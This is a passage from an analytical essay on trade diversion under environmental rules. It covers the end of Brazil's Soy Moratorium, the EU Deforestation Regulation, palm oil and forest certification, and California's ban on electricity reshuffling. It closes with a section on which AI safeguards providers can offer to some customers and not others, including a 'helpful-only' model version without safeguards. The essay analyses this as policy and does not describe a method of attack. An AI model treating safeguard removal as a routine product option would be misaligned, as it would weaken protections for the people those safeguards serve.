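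On 12 August 2026 the Supreme Court upheld both the Soy Moratorium and the state laws that punish companies for joining it. Justice Flávio Dino reasoned that companies are free to make such agreements and states are not obliged to grant them benefits (Macia, 2026, *STF valida moratória da soja*). CADE dropped its case in September and closed it permanently on 7 October (Lefosse, 2026, *Soy Moratorium*).

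Traders could therefore legally revive the pact, but they would again lose their tax benefits in Mato Grosso. ABIOVE welcomed the ruling and spoke of the pact in the past tense, according to the Associated Press' *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy* (2026). The only recent foreign pressure of comparable size came from the United States. Rausch and colleagues report that in June 2026 the US trade representative cited the Mato Grosso law as an unfair advantage when setting out the basis for a 25% tariff on Brazil.

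### After the Moratorium

Rausch and colleagues expect the end of the pact to cause another 1.4 million hectares of deforestation in the Amazon over ten years, plus or minus 0.67 million hectares. That is about 17% of what the Brazilian Amazon lost in the past decade. Some of the paper's authors work for WWF or Greenpeace, whose Brazilian branches supported the pact in the court case. The forecast also extrapolates from the pact's past effect and leaves out newer influences such as the region's growing biofuel industry.

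The worldwide loss would probably be smaller. Villoria and colleagues found that every 100 hectares the pact saved in the Amazon as a whole came with about 41 hectares of clearing in other regions or countries. If ending the pact reversed both effects, the net loss would be about 800,000 hectares, and somewhat less of the Cerrado would be cleared.

Deforestation has not visibly increased yet. According to El Periódico's *Amazonía brasileña* (2026), satellite alerts covered 2,874 square kilometres of the Amazon in the year to July 2026, down from 4,495 the year before. This is a weak test of the pact because the traders left five months into that year, the government was enforcing forest law vigorously, and farmers usually turn cleared forest into pasture before they plant crops on it. André Lima, who is responsible for deforestation control at Brazil's environment ministry, told Associated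 Press that legal clearing makes up only 10–15% of forest loss. He expects soy to increase legal clearing, although total deforestation could keep falling if enforcement continues.

Traders have kept some of their controls. ABIOVE said it would keep checking soy for deforestation because EU buyers require it, according to Superinteressante's *Fim de “moratória da soja” ameaça a Amazônia*. Tiago Reis of WWF-Brazil, one of the paper's authors, told the magazine that this would split the market, with checked soy going to Europe and unchecked soy going to Asia and Brazilian buyers. He may be too pessimistic about the unchecked soy, since Brazilian law still forbids traders to buy soy from illegally cleared land and most of the departing companies still have their own public commitments.

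The soy that can most easily enter the less demanding markets comes from land that is already cleared. Rausch and colleagues count about 739,000 hectares suitable for soy that were legally cleared after July 2008. Traders can now ship soy from that land to China without any more clearing, so for the first few years the split could be visible in trade records but not in satellite images of the forest.

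## Do import laws reduce diversion or increase it?

When Brazil's soy traders left the Moratorium, they said they would keep checking soy for deforestation because EU buyers require it. Those buyers need the checks to comply with the EU Deforestation Regulation (EUDR), which bans goods linked to recent deforestation from the EU market. It covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soy, wood and many products made from them. It replaces the Timber Regulation, which required only that wood be legally harvested.

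### What the law requires

A company that imports any of these goods into the EU must show that nobody has cleared forest since 31 December 2020 on the land where they were produced, and that the producers obeyed their own country's laws.

A crushing plant in Spain that imports soybeans from Brazil must collect the coordinates of the plots where the beans grew, check those plots for clearing, and reduce any serious risk that its information is wrong. It then files a due diligence statement in an EU database, which issues a reference number that the plant must give to customs. Missing information can delay the cargo, according to Matheson's *EU Deforestation Regulation* (2026), a law firm guide. Companies that handle the goods later have lighter duties, mainly recording their suppliers and customers, according to tv3.lt's *Pirkėjams*, a Lithuanian news article.

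The European Commission also classes countries as low, standard or high risk, which affects how often national authorities check importers. Brazil, Argentina, Paraguay and Bolivia are standard risk. Sharma and Villoria report that authorities must check at least 3% of the companies sourcing soy from these countries each year. The maximum fine must be at least 4% of a company's annual turnover in the EU. Authorities can also confiscate goods or temporarily ban a company from selling them.

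Fines alone wouldn't deter much at that rate of checks. If every check exposed a violation and led to a 4% fine, a company that cheated constantly would lose an average of 0.12% of its EU turnover a year. Complying would probably cost more than that. But confiscated cargoes and sales bans could hurt much more than fines, and authorities could concentrate checks on companies they already suspect.

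Some goods are exempt because they aren't on the law's product list. The EUDR covers chairs, which the Timber Regulation left out. For soy, the list includes beans, flour, oil and oilcake but not chicken, so a European supermarket can still import chickens that ate soy from newly cleared land.

*Brussels adopts implementation measures for EU's Deforestation Regulation* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the Commission adopted measures on the product list in July 2026. The list changed in September. According to tv3.lt, cattle hides and some rubber goods were removed, while instant coffee and some palm oil derivatives were added, but the rules for the added products start only on 30 December 2027. Until then, a factory outside the EU can make instant coffee from beans grown on newly cleared land and sell it in the EU.

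### Two years late

The EU adopted the law in 2023 and planned to apply it to larger companies from the end of 2024, but twice postponed it by a year. As of early December 2026, it was due to apply from 30 December, according to Matheson. In late October, Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026) had reported the same date. Most micro and small businesses have until 30 June 2027, but George Z. Georgiou & Associates' *Navigating The EU Deforestation Regulation* (2026) notes that those already covered by the Timber Regulation must comply from December 2026.

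The Commission reviewed the law in May 2026. 3BL Media's *EUDR 2026*, an article for companies preparing to comply, reports that there will be no further delay and that compliance costs are down by 75%. Cheaper paperwork could reduce diversion by giving honest growers less reason to avoid Europe, but it wouldn't give anyone else a reason to stop clearing forest.

Some governments seem unprepared to enforce the law. On 19 November the Commission began legal proceedings against Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland, according to EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026). EU countries had until 30 December 2023 to name the authorities that would carry out checks. Bulgaria had named them for every commodity except rubber, while the other three had named none or had not told the Commission. They have two months to reply, by which time the law should already apply. Ireland published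 its draft penalties only in August 2026.

Goods move freely once inside the EU, so an importer with doubtful papers could choose a port where nobody checks. Diversion would then happen within the demanding market.

### Every seller to Europe, but only what they sell there

A label affects only the buyers who want it, so Spanish feed companies could ignore the promises of their Dutch competitors. The EUDR removes that choice because it applies to any company that places these goods on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It covers exports too, so Dutch food manufacturers will have to show that any uncertified palm oil in the products they export didn't come from recently cleared forest.

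In the threshold test, the law raises D from the amount that careful Europeans want to everything Europe buys. For soy, D is still far below S. Even if the clean share of the world's soy fell by one percentage point every year, it would take more than 80 years to reach the share that Europe buys.

The EUDR also requires stricter sorting than many certificates do. A palm oil refinery that uses mass balance will have to keep oil from newly cleared land out of its shipments to Hamburg and sell it in Mumbai or another less demanding market. An import law therefore increases diversion almost by design. A trader can ship compliant soybeans to Rotterdam and soybeans from newly cleared land to Shanghai without breaking the law, because the EUDR doesn't regulate what companies sell elsewhere.

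Some goods from old farms will also leave the European market, because their growers can't prove that they comply. Sharma and Villoria cite mapping costs of $30–40 per plot. Spread over one year's output, that is about one cent a tonne for a soy farm that harvests 3,500 tonnes from one large plot, but $60–80 a tonne for a smallholder who sells half a tonne of cocoa. A map lasts longer than a year, so the true cost per tonne is lower, but someone has to pay for the map before the first sale.

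### What the trade models predict

Sharma and Villoria used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their markets and the cost of trading between them. They estimated how soy trade among 90 countries responded to tariffs between 2007 and 2017. They then simulated the EUDR as an extra tariff on soy entering Europe in 2022.

The researchers assume that compliance adds 6% to the cost. The EU's impact assessment implied an increase of 0.3–4.3%, while the European feed industry expected compliant soybean meal to cost 5–10% more. If costs really have fallen by 75% since then, 6% becomes 1.5%, which is below the lowest figure they tested.

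An extra cost of 6% may hardly change trade patterns, because every foreign supplier bears it and Europe depends heavily on imports. Europeans mostly pay more for soy from the same places. The large shift to China comes in a harsher scenario, where Brazil, Argentina and Paraguay don't comply and lose the whole European market. Brazil's soybean exports to China then rise by 12% and Paraguay's by 17%, while American exports to the EU roughly triple. Brazil's exports of soybean meal to China grow almost thirteenfold, but from a tiny base, since China imports hardly any meal.

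That scenario is far from what the law does. Most Brazilian soy farms could meet the law's requirements, so Brazil has little reason to give up on Europe altogether. The estimate of how soybean trade responds to tariffs is also too imprecise to rule out no response, although the general pattern held when the researchers varied the estimate. Some of the figures are hard to believe. The modelled EU loss on soybeans is $18.2 billion, yet the compliance costs quoted in the same paper imply that the EU spent only about €11 billion a year on all its soy imports.

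More importantly, the model holds each country's output fixed, so it can show who buys the soy but not whether anyone clears less land. The paper's warning that the EUDR may do little for forests is therefore an inference from trade patterns. One result suggests the law could help forests, because soybean farmers in the three excluded countries receive lower prices, which in reality would discourage some of them from planting more.

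*Unravelling the Global Impact of the EU Deforestation Regulation* (Ringwald, Leclère and colleagues, 2026) also applies a gravity model to soybeans, using trade data from 2009 to 2018. Both papers have to infer how companies will respond to the law from data that predate it.

In *Deforestation-free trade*, Zamani and Pelikan (2026) allow production and land use to change. Their model, MAGNET, projects the whole world economy to 2034. Nobody had measured the cost of the EUDR, so they used World Bank estimates for similar products under the Timber Regulation. They took the highest value, equivalent to a 150% tariff. Averaged over all the trade in each sector, this comes to roughly 2–60%.

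They chose 6% as an upper bound, and some of the results look extreme. When the EU restricts goods from every country, its oilseed imports fall by 34% and its paper imports by 80%, which paperwork seems unlikely to cause. But 6% could be too low for a law that governments enforce seriously. Zamani and Pelikan cite a study that found the American ban on illegal timber raised import prices by 30–40%.

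The table shows their three scenarios, each compared with a future without new rules. The last column adds the two kinds of forest together.

| Who restricts imports, and from where | Oilseed output in high-deforestation countries | Unmanaged forest worldwide, million hectares | Managed forest worldwide, million hectares | All forest, million hectares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, from all countries | −0.5% | +1.0 | −1.7 | −0.7 |
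| EU, from high-deforestation countries | −2.1% | +2.7 | −1.5 | +1.2 |
| All importers, from high-deforestation countries | −22.5% | +14.5 | −18.1 | −3.6 |

Europe acting alone barely affects oilseed production in the countries that lose the most forest. If every importer joined in, production there would fall by more than a fifth.

Most of the gain in unmanaged forest is existing forest that people stop managing because its wood earns them less. Under the worldwide rule, total forest area shrinks, partly because farmers in places such as North America expand their cropland to replace the lost oilseeds. These totals count every hectare equally, though a hectare of rainforest may well be worth more than a hectare of managed forest elsewhere. Zamani and Pelikan warn that their land-use results are approximate.

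The researchers find little diversion. When the EU restricts goods from everywhere, high-deforestation countries sell $0.5 billion more oilseeds to China and $0.2 billion more vegetable oil to the rest of Asia. Both amounts are negligible next to the sales those countries lose in Europe. *Beyond Borders*, apparently an earlier draft of the same study, uses the same model and similar scenarios but concludes that EU-only rules mainly shift trade to markets such as China, the Middle East and North Africa. The finding of little diversion may therefore depend on fairly small modelling choices.

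Whether supply can adjust explains much of the difference from the soy forecast. If output can't change, any soy that Europe refuses has to go to another buyer, but some farmers grow less if they have years to adjust. Villoria and colleagues' more hopeful forecast depends instead on the assumption that traders would apply a European rule to everything they buy in Brazil.

Neither Sharma and Villoria nor Zamani and Pelikan distinguish old farms from new clearings within a country. In both models, a barrier against Brazil affects all Brazilian soy equally, so exporters can't avoid it by sending soy from old farms to Europe and the rest to China. The real law allows them to do this, and it is probably the cheapest way to comply. Production and forests would then change less than in the harsher scenarios, even though more soy would switch destinations.

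Sharma and Villoria also cite a forecast by the consultancy KPMG that the EUDR will prevent about 72,000 hectares of deforestation a year, which is only 0.7% of the world total.

### Preparing to comply

Some soy traders already have systems to identify beans that would comply with the EUDR, but these systems are weak evidence that the law will protect forests. A trader would need the same maps and satellite images whether it planned to stop buying beans from newly cleared land or to send them to China. We can distinguish the two plans only by looking at what happens to the beans that don't comply, and until the law applies, traders can still sell those beans in Europe.

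We cannot credit the EUDR with the recent fall in Amazon deforestation, because Brazil's government was vigorously enforcing its own forest laws at the same time. The EUDR might have had some effect before it applied, since anyone who cleared land after 2020 risked losing access to the European market, but two postponements gave farmers good reason to doubt that threat.

The preparations could still be useful beyond Europe. Once someone has mapped a farm, the local government can use the map to find illegal clearing, and another importing country can ask for the same proof at little extra cost. Sharma and Villoria cite the EU's chemicals law as a precedent. Trading partners gradually adopted its standards to keep their access to the European market.

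China would matter most for soy because it takes most of Brazil's soybean exports. If it had an import rule, traders would have far fewer places to send beans that failed, so the rule would be much more likely to change production than a European one. Zamani and Pelikan say China's food security policies limit how far it can align with EU standards, but they think market incentives and cooperation could bring partial convergence.

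### Cocoa is a better test

European buyers matter much more to cocoa growers than to soy growers. Zamani and Pelikan single out cocoa and coffee as goods where the EU has a significant market share and its consumers could face higher prices.

Suppose, as a round number, that Europe buys half the world's cocoa. An exporter that sends half its beans there would save money by applying one standard to all of them if separation cost more per tonne than compliance. For soy, Europe's share is smaller, so separation would have to cost several times as much as compliance. Open Access Government cites an estimate that compliance adds only about 1% to the cost of cocoa. If that is right, even a modest separation cost could lead an exporter to adopt a single standard.

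Even though Europe buys half the world's cocoa, it could fill its orders by reshuffling supply, without changing any farm, as long as at least half the crop came from compliant land. The true share is probably much higher. Cocoa trees take several years to bear fruit, so few of the beans on sale in 2026 can come from land cleared after 2020.

Proof is therefore likely to run short first. If only 30% of the world's cocoa came from mapped plots, European buyers would have to get another 20% mapped or go short. They would probably pay for much of the mapping, directly or through higher prices. Growers without maps would have to sell to less demanding markets, even if they had not cleared any forest for decades.

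Any effect on forests would come later and would depend on what farmers expect. A farmer who clears forest in 2027 might have cocoa to sell in the early 2030s, but under the current cut-off he could not sell it to Europe. As long as few farmers are in that position, buyers elsewhere can take all their beans at close to the ordinary price, so losing the European market is only a weak deterrent. The deterrent would be much stronger if exporters who depend on Europe refused to handle any unmapped beans, because the farmer might then have no buyer within reach. The Soy Moratorium worked similarly, and an import law seems more likely to have this effect in cocoa than in soy.

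## What has been tried to stop diversion?

An import law applies only to imported goods, so traders can comply by choosing which goods to send. Other measures against diversion aim to remove that choice. Some certification schemes set rules for everything a member produces, and some governments regulate companies as well as shipments. Campaigners and officials have also tried to win over the remaining buyers and the producing countries, and California banned reshuffling itself.

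### Rules for everything a member produces

Without a company-wide rule, a palm oil company with ten estates could certify two for its European customers and clear forest on the other eight. The RSPO tries to prevent this with a deadline. The certification rules in RSPO (2020) required a company to certify all its estates and mills within five years of joining, and any it bought later within three. The RSPO brought in a revised version of the rules in May 2026.

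The 2020 rules also set minimum conditions for estates still waiting for a certificate. The company could not replace primary forest there, and it had to be resolving any land and labour disputes. Auditors needed more than the company's word that it met these conditions. If the company ignored a breach on an uncertified estate, such as clearing primary forest to supply Mumbai, it could lose the certificates of estates that had already passed, and therefore certified sales in markets such as Hamburg.

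The RSPO's secretariat could extend the deadline. A company could also leave the RSPO. If it sold 200,000 tonnes of certified oil a year at a premium of $10 a tonne, leaving would cost it $2 million a year, plus any profit from customers who refuse uncertified oil. The cost of leaving is low because so much certified oil goes unsold, which keeps premiums low.

Salim Ivomas, the palm oil arm of Indonesia's biggest food company, Indofood, was the fourth-largest company in the RSPO before it left in 2019, according to Rainforest Action Network's *Indonesian Food Giant Indofood’s Palm Oil Arm Terminated From Sustainability Certification*. The complaint against it concerned workers' rights at a subsidiary, Lonsum, rather than forests, but forest cases carry the same penalties. RSPO reports that its complaints panel ruled against the company in November 2018 and set a final deadline of 8 February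 2019. Salim Ivomas gave notice of its resignation that day. The panel expelled the parent company and its subsidiaries before the notice ran out, so the whole group lost its certificates.

Six months later Indofood was planning to expand its palm oil business. *Indofood goes ahead with palm oil expansion despite Citigroup's withdrawal* (Rahman, 2019) reports that Citigroup had cancelled a $140 million credit facility after Salim Ivomas left the RSPO. An Indofood director said this was no problem because the company had used only a small part of the facility and other banks were still lending. According to The Palm Scribe's *Salim Ivomas Resigns from the RSPO*, Salim Ivomas complained that the panel had ignored its evidence and said it would now concentrate on Indonesia's own mandatory palm oil standard. After the RSPO's heaviest penalty, the company was still growing and no longer had to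 follow RSPO rules.

Nestlé responded differently when the RSPO suspended it and all its subsidiaries in June 2018. The RSPO did so because Nestlé had filed no report for 2016 and no dated plan with its report for 2017, according to The Star's *Palm oil sustainability group suspends Nestle on failure to submit report* (2018). It reinstated Nestlé within three weeks. Food Business Africa's *Nestlé and PepsiCo to end partnership with Indonesia’s palm oil company Indofood* reports that Nestlé had submitted a plan to buy only certified oil by 2023. Nestlé sells chocolate to Europeans, so it had more to lose from a public suspension than a company selling cooking oil to Indonesians. But Nestlé only had to write a plan, while Salim Ivomas had to change how it treated its workers, so comparing the two cases doesn't isolate the effect of reputation.

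Penalties can make diversion worse. In January 2020, RSPO (2020) announced that its complaints panel had halted the certification of every uncertified unit belonging to FGV, another large grower, because the company had not followed an earlier ruling. Until the panel lifted the halt, FGV could sell oil from those units only to buyers who didn't ask for an RSPO certificate. Other members have left before an investigation could finish. Bakrie Sumatera Plantations resigned after learning who would investigate it, according to RSPO's *Public censure of PT Bakrie Sumatera Plantations Tbk*.

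The FSC sets minimum standards for a whole corporate group without requiring it to certify everything. Its *Policy for Association* lists six activities, including illegal logging and the conversion of natural forest, that a member's entire group must avoid, even in uncertified operations. If any part of the group breaks these rules, the FSC can impose conditions with a deadline or end its association with the whole group. An expelled group can apply to return once it has completed an independently developed plan to repair the damage.

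One such ban barred the Indonesian pulp and paper company APRIL from using the FSC's trademark. APRIL tried to rejoin almost a decade later, according to Holder's *APRIL seeks renewed Forest Stewardship Council affiliation after decade-long ban*. By October 2025, two major Indonesian forestry companies were going through the repair process, according to Soeprihanto (2025) in *Motion 28 at FSC General Assembly risks stalling remedy progress*. He estimates that they might restore up to 1 million hectares, and he expects certification to reopen markets that had excluded Indonesian products. He may overstate these benefits, since he speaks for the country's forest concession holders. Still, companies would be very unlikely to make these efforts if exclusion cost them nothing.

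APRIL remained a large exporter despite the ban, and its customers abroad were evidently willing to buy paper without an FSC label. Exclusion from a scheme can make a company want to return, but until it is readmitted, it sells everything to buyers who don't care about the scheme.

### Laws that follow the company

A company that leaves a certification scheme must still obey the law of its home country. Since 2017 France has required its largest companies to publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious harm to people and the environment. This duty of vigilance covers their subsidiaries and regular suppliers abroad, whoever buys the product.

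In 2021 Indigenous organisations and campaign groups sued the French supermarket group Casino in France over beef that they said came from cleared land in the Amazon. They argued that Casino's plan did too little to keep such beef out of its South American stores. Casino owned a Brazilian chain, Pão de Açúcar, that sold Brazilian beef in Brazil, so no European import law could apply to that beef.

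Casino gave up control of Pão de Açúcar in 2024, when it was struggling with debt. A court could still order Casino to compensate people for past harm, but Casino no longer decides where the stores buy beef. Laws on companies generally have this weakness, because a business with bad suppliers can pass to an owner the law doesn't cover while the suppliers carry on as before.

In 2024 the EU adopted a similar law, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, and then cut it back before it applied. Under the revision agreed in December 2025, it will apply from July 2029 to European companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and to foreign companies with €1.5 billion in turnover within the EU. The revision also dropped a common EU rule on when victims can sue, leaving that to national law.

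These thresholds leave out many exporters. If the EU spends about €11 billion a year on soy, a foreign trader that sold nothing else there would need about 14% of that market before the directive applied to it. The directive may well cover the multinational grain traders, because they sell many other goods in Europe, but a company that sells only to Asia has no European turnover. ALZ Grãos, the joint venture that buys soy on Brazil's frontier, is one such company. It has three parent companies, and if none of them controls it, it may not count as anyone's subsidiary.

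Bastos Lima and Schilling-Vacaflor propose that Europe should regulate companies that trade or finance these commodities, regardless of who consumes them. Including lenders would help with companies that have no European customers, but the Indofood case suggests the effect would be limited. After Citigroup left, Indofood's lenders included the Dutch bank Rabobank, which a European law could cover, but also Japan's MUFG and several Indonesian banks, which might have lent more in its place.

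### Winning over other buyers and governments

Diversion depends on other markets accepting the refused goods, so the most direct remedy is to persuade those markets to ask for the same standard. For soy, the result of the threshold test is surprisingly discouraging. If China joined the EU in refusing soy from newly cleared land, the two would still account for only about 55% of world imports of beans and meal. If 97% of the world's soy already complies, they could get all they need by reshuffling existing supplies.

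Brazil's soy trade looks more promising. China and the EU together take nearly 90% of its soybean exports, about the same share of the market that the Soy Moratorium covered in the Amazon. If both refused a frontier farmer's soy, the farmer would have to find a Brazilian buyer or one of the few exporters that serve other countries. Brazilian demand is large, so some farmers would find one, but many would be too far away.

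Voluntary efforts in Asia have been modest. In 2018 the RSPO and WWF helped set up alliances of palm oil buyers in China and India, which encourage companies to buy certified oil but can't require them to. The alliance in China may have contributed to the rise since 2019 in the share of the country's palm oil that is certified.

China has gone further with timber. Its revised Forest Law, which took effect in July 2020, forbids anyone to buy, process or transport wood they clearly know to be illegally logged. This knowledge requirement weakens the law, because a Chinese importer may be safer not asking where a log came from, whereas European law requires importers to ask.

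Producing countries can remove the incentive to divert by applying the same rule to all exports. Indonesia's timber legality system, known as SVLK, requires exporters to prove that their wood is legal whether they ship it to China or Europe, so they can't avoid the paperwork by switching markets. But the standard is only as strict as Indonesian law, which has allowed companies to turn natural forest into plantations.

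A government can also stop production altogether. In November 2026 Indonesia revoked forestry licences covering 338,536 hectares held by RAPP, APRIL's pulp and paper unit, over peatland fires, illegal plantations and encroachment into protected areas. RAPP says it followed the rules and did not cause the fires (Valenta, *RGE’s Indonesian pulp and paper unit defends operations after revocation*). If the authorities keep loggers off that land, nobody can buy its wood. But forests are no better off if the government gives the land to another company that manages it equally badly, or if RAPP's mill replaces the wood with supplies from newly cleared land elsewhere.

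Certifying a whole district is meant to combine public authority with buyers' money. Local officials, growers and mills bring all the farms in the district up to a standard, so the district produces no uncertified goods to divert. This also helps smallholders, who can share the cost of maps and audits. The danger is that districts with little forest left will sign up first because they have least to give up. European buyers could then get all their supplies from those districts while growers elsewhere kept clearing forest.

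Bastos Lima and Schilling-Vacaflor suggest that Europe pay for alternatives to clearing on the frontier, as well as refusing goods that fail its standards. This would include support for smallholders and Indigenous peoples who use the land more sustainably. Europe's small share of the soy trade would then matter much less, because the effect of the money would not depend on how much soy Europe bought. Donors would still have to work out which forest would have been cleared without the money, and whether the clearing had just moved elsewhere.

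### California's ban on reshuffling

California officials had already worried that the state's electricity companies could meet a carbon cap by swapping contracts with neighbouring states. The state's carbon market, which began in 2013, made electricity importers responsible for emissions from the power plants they bought from and prohibited such swaps, known as reshuffling.

The rule defined reshuffling as "any plan, scheme, or artifice" to get credit for emissions reductions that had not occurred. Legal Planet's *The trouble with resource shuffling* compares this definition to saying that the regulator would know reshuffling when it saw it. According to *Downstream regulation of CO2 emissions in California's electricity sector* (Bushnell, Chen and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2013), whoever reported a company's emissions had to sign a statement, under penalty of perjury, that the company had not engaged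 in reshuffling.

A better definition is hard to write. Suppose a Californian utility drops its contract with a coal plant in Arizona and buys gas power instead. Emissions fall if the coal plant closes, but not if an Arizona utility takes over the contract and gives up its own gas power, because the two utilities have then only swapped power sources. The Californian utility does the same thing in both cases, and it may not know what will happen to the plant when it signs the statement.

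In August 2012 a federal energy commissioner complained that California had banned reshuffling without defining it and was alarming the companies that sold it power. Those companies supplied at least a quarter of the state's electricity. The state's regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), suspended the requirement to sign a statement denying reshuffling for 18 months and listed 13 practices that would not count as reshuffling.

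Two of these exemptions, known as safe harbours, did most to weaken the ban, according to *Comments on Proposed Cap-and-Trade Regulations, 15-Day Changes* (Cullenward, 2014). One allowed a company to replace power from a contract it had ended for any reason other than reducing its carbon obligations. A company could nearly always name another reason, such as local air pollution or cost. The other allowed it to replace power from plants covered by a separate state rule against new long-term deals with high-emission plants. CARB presumably wanted utilities to get out of old coal contracts, but the exemption applied no matter who would buy the coal power next.

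Cullenward and a colleague estimated that swaps of coal contracts alone could let 108–187 million tonnes of carbon dioxide escape the cap through 2020. CARB's independent economists estimated that all kinds of reshuffling together could let 120–360 million tonnes escape, or 15–45 million tonnes a year over the market's first eight years.

By April 2014 Cullenward had identified three deals that he thought accounted for 30–60 million tonnes. Southern California Edison had sold its share of the Four Corners coal plant to an Arizona utility. California's water department had let a contract with a Nevada coal plant expire, and Los Angeles was planning to leave another coal plant in Arizona before its contract ended. The Los Angeles utility told the city council that leaving would spare it from buying emission credits, which is close to admitting reshuffling. Cullenward thought the exemptions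 would protect the utility because it had also given other reasons for leaving.

Importers could also hide where their power came from. CARB counted power of unknown origin as if it came from a fairly clean gas plant. Bushnell and his co-authors calculate that if importers had hidden the source of all the coal power California imported in 2009, reported emissions would have fallen by about 10 million tonnes without any change at any power plant.

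#### What happened to emissions?

Lo Prete, Tyagi and Xu (2022), in *California's cap-and-trade program and emission leakage in the Western Interconnection*, estimated leakage in two ways. They simulated the western electricity market with and without the carbon cap, and they compared coal and gas plants on the western grid with similar plants in Texas and the east before and after cap-and-trade began. The table shows the leakage rates they found.

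| Year | Simulation | Comparison of actual plants |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 96% | 41–218% |
| 2016 | 83% | 17–177% |

At 100% leakage, the cap does not reduce total emissions, and above that it raises them. The simulation suggests that most of California's reduction leaked away. The comparison of actual plants also points to some leakage, since even its lowest figures are well above zero, but it doesn't show whether the policy mostly worked or raised total emissions. Lo Prete and colleagues conclude only that the evidence is consistent with some reshuffling.

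CARB disagrees. Its *Review of Potential for Resource Shuffling in the Electricity Sector*, published in February 2020, reports no evidence of reshuffling. Emissions from California's electricity fell by 30% between 2013 and 2017, and emissions in the rest of the West fell too. But falling emissions elsewhere don't rule out reshuffling, because cheap gas and renewable power were replacing coal anyway. Emissions in other states might have fallen faster without California's swaps. CARB itself had found leakage through a regional short-term power market in 2015, but it says later rule changes addressed this.

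Coal plant closures give CARB a better argument. Two-thirds of the coal capacity that once had contracts with California had closed by 2020, and the rest was due to close or switch fuels. Coal generation across the West fell by only about a quarter between 2013 and 2018. The first figure measures capacity and the second generation, and California's old plants may have been due for closure anyway, but losing a large customer could have made some of them close sooner. A swap can add emissions only while the plant keeps running, so the early forecasts of leakage through 2020 may have been too high.

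Cullenward suggested making companies keep responsibility for a contract's emissions after they transfer the contract to an out-of-state buyer. A utility would then gain nothing from selling its coal contract to a buyer in Arizona, and CARB wouldn't need to prove why it had sold. But the rule could also punish a utility for emissions it could no longer reduce.

He also proposed lowering the cap to allow for leakage. Rossi and Smith argue in *Electric Power Resource "Shuffling" and Subnational Carbon Regulation* (2014) that California can't solve the problem alone without an aggressive cut of this kind, and that federal regulators of the wholesale power market are better placed to solve it. Utilities could meet a slightly lower cap with more swaps, so lowering it would start to change how the West generates power only once Californian buyers had used up the clean electricity they could get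 from their neighbours.

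## Which AI safeguards can be given to some customers and not others?

A Californian utility that wants to report cleaner power has to contract with another power plant, and a soy trader that serves two markets may need a second silo. An AI company can sometimes give two customers different products by changing a setting on its own servers. It can't do this with every safeguard, because some are part of the model itself, while others are separate programs that run alongside it.

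### One version or two?

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, written while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) ask when EU rules on AI would change products sold elsewhere. A company that wants to keep its European customers must build a version that follows EU rules. If it sells that version everywhere, it pays the running costs of compliance even for customers who did not ask for it, some of whom may like the product less. If it keeps a second version for the rest of the world, it has to develop, test and maintain both, and work out which customers should get which.

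The cost of a second version depends largely on how early in development it has to diverge from the first. Siegmann and Anderljung use the term "early forking" for changes near the start, such as different training data, which may force a company to train two models. They put the cost of training GPT-3, a leading language model of 2020, at about $4.6 million, and report that the computing power used to train leading models had been doubling roughly every six months. Late changes can cost very little. Tesla, for example, restricted its Autopilot in Europe through a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

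Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million customers outside Europe would each pay $5 a year more for a model without a certain safeguard. Selling it to them would bring in an extra $5 million a year. If removing the safeguard requires a second training run costing $200 million, the company will probably sell everyone the safeguarded model. If it only requires turning off a filter, at a cost of $500,000 a year, the company has good reason to sell both versions.

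AI also differs from soy in the cost of extending compliance to every customer. Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU's share of world spending on AI at 5–20%. A soy exporter with that share of its sales in Europe would rarely find it worthwhile to meet the European standard for everything it sells, because each extra tonne of compliant soy adds to the cost. Much of the cost of an AI safeguard comes before the first sale. Some costs grow with the number of users, especially when people have to check what the system does. For example, one report estimated that Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators. For an automated safeguard, the largest continuing cost may be lost business from customers it annoys.

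Companies can often satisfy a rule in more than one way. To make a model less biased, a developer could train it on different data from the start or fine-tune it, which means training a finished model further. Companies will presumably choose the cheaper method, which is often the one applied later in development. A rule that demands a result but not a method is therefore more likely to produce two versions of a model than a rule about training data is.

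In Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, Engler expects the Act to have less influence abroad. He thinks manufacturers of machines with AI inside will often follow EU rules everywhere, since a second production line is expensive. He expects the same of platforms such as LinkedIn, whose algorithms learn from a single worldwide network of users. But he points out that software is much more flexible than a production line. A company that builds software to screen job applications already makes separate models for different jobs and languages, so it can follow EU rules for its European models and skip expensive steps such as human oversight elsewhere.

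Engler thinks a European rule that chatbots must identify themselves as AI will lead websites to show the notice to everyone, because it is so easy to add. Siegmann and Anderljung reply that companies could just as easily show it only to Europeans, so its use elsewhere depends on whether customers there value it. They seem to have the better argument for large companies, although the owner of a small website may not bother to check where each visitor lives.

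### From training data to country blocks

The table lists the main safeguards in the order in which a company builds and sells a model.

| Safeguard | What a second version requires | Can the provider change it for one customer? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of training data | Training another model | No |
| Training in behaviour | Further training, and running two models | Only by supplying a different model |
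| Filters on requests and answers | A different setting | Yes |
| Monitoring | A different setting, and people to follow up alerts | Yes |
| Identity checks | Work on each application | Yes |
| Regional blocking | A check on where the customer is | Yes, but usually for a whole country |

**Training data.** A developer could leave papers on dangerous pathogens out of the training data. Every customer, including a laboratory working on vaccines, would then get a model trained without those papers. Of the safeguards in the table, this one is the most likely to reach customers who never asked for it. Because it would also affect laboratories, a developer that earns a lot from them may decide not to use it.

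**Training in behaviour.** After the first round of training, developers train the model to behave in certain ways, such as refusing harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes this process for the company's Claude models. It also mentions a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which exists during training and is used for testing. A developer with such a version could sell it without paying for another full training run, though it would have to test and run two models.

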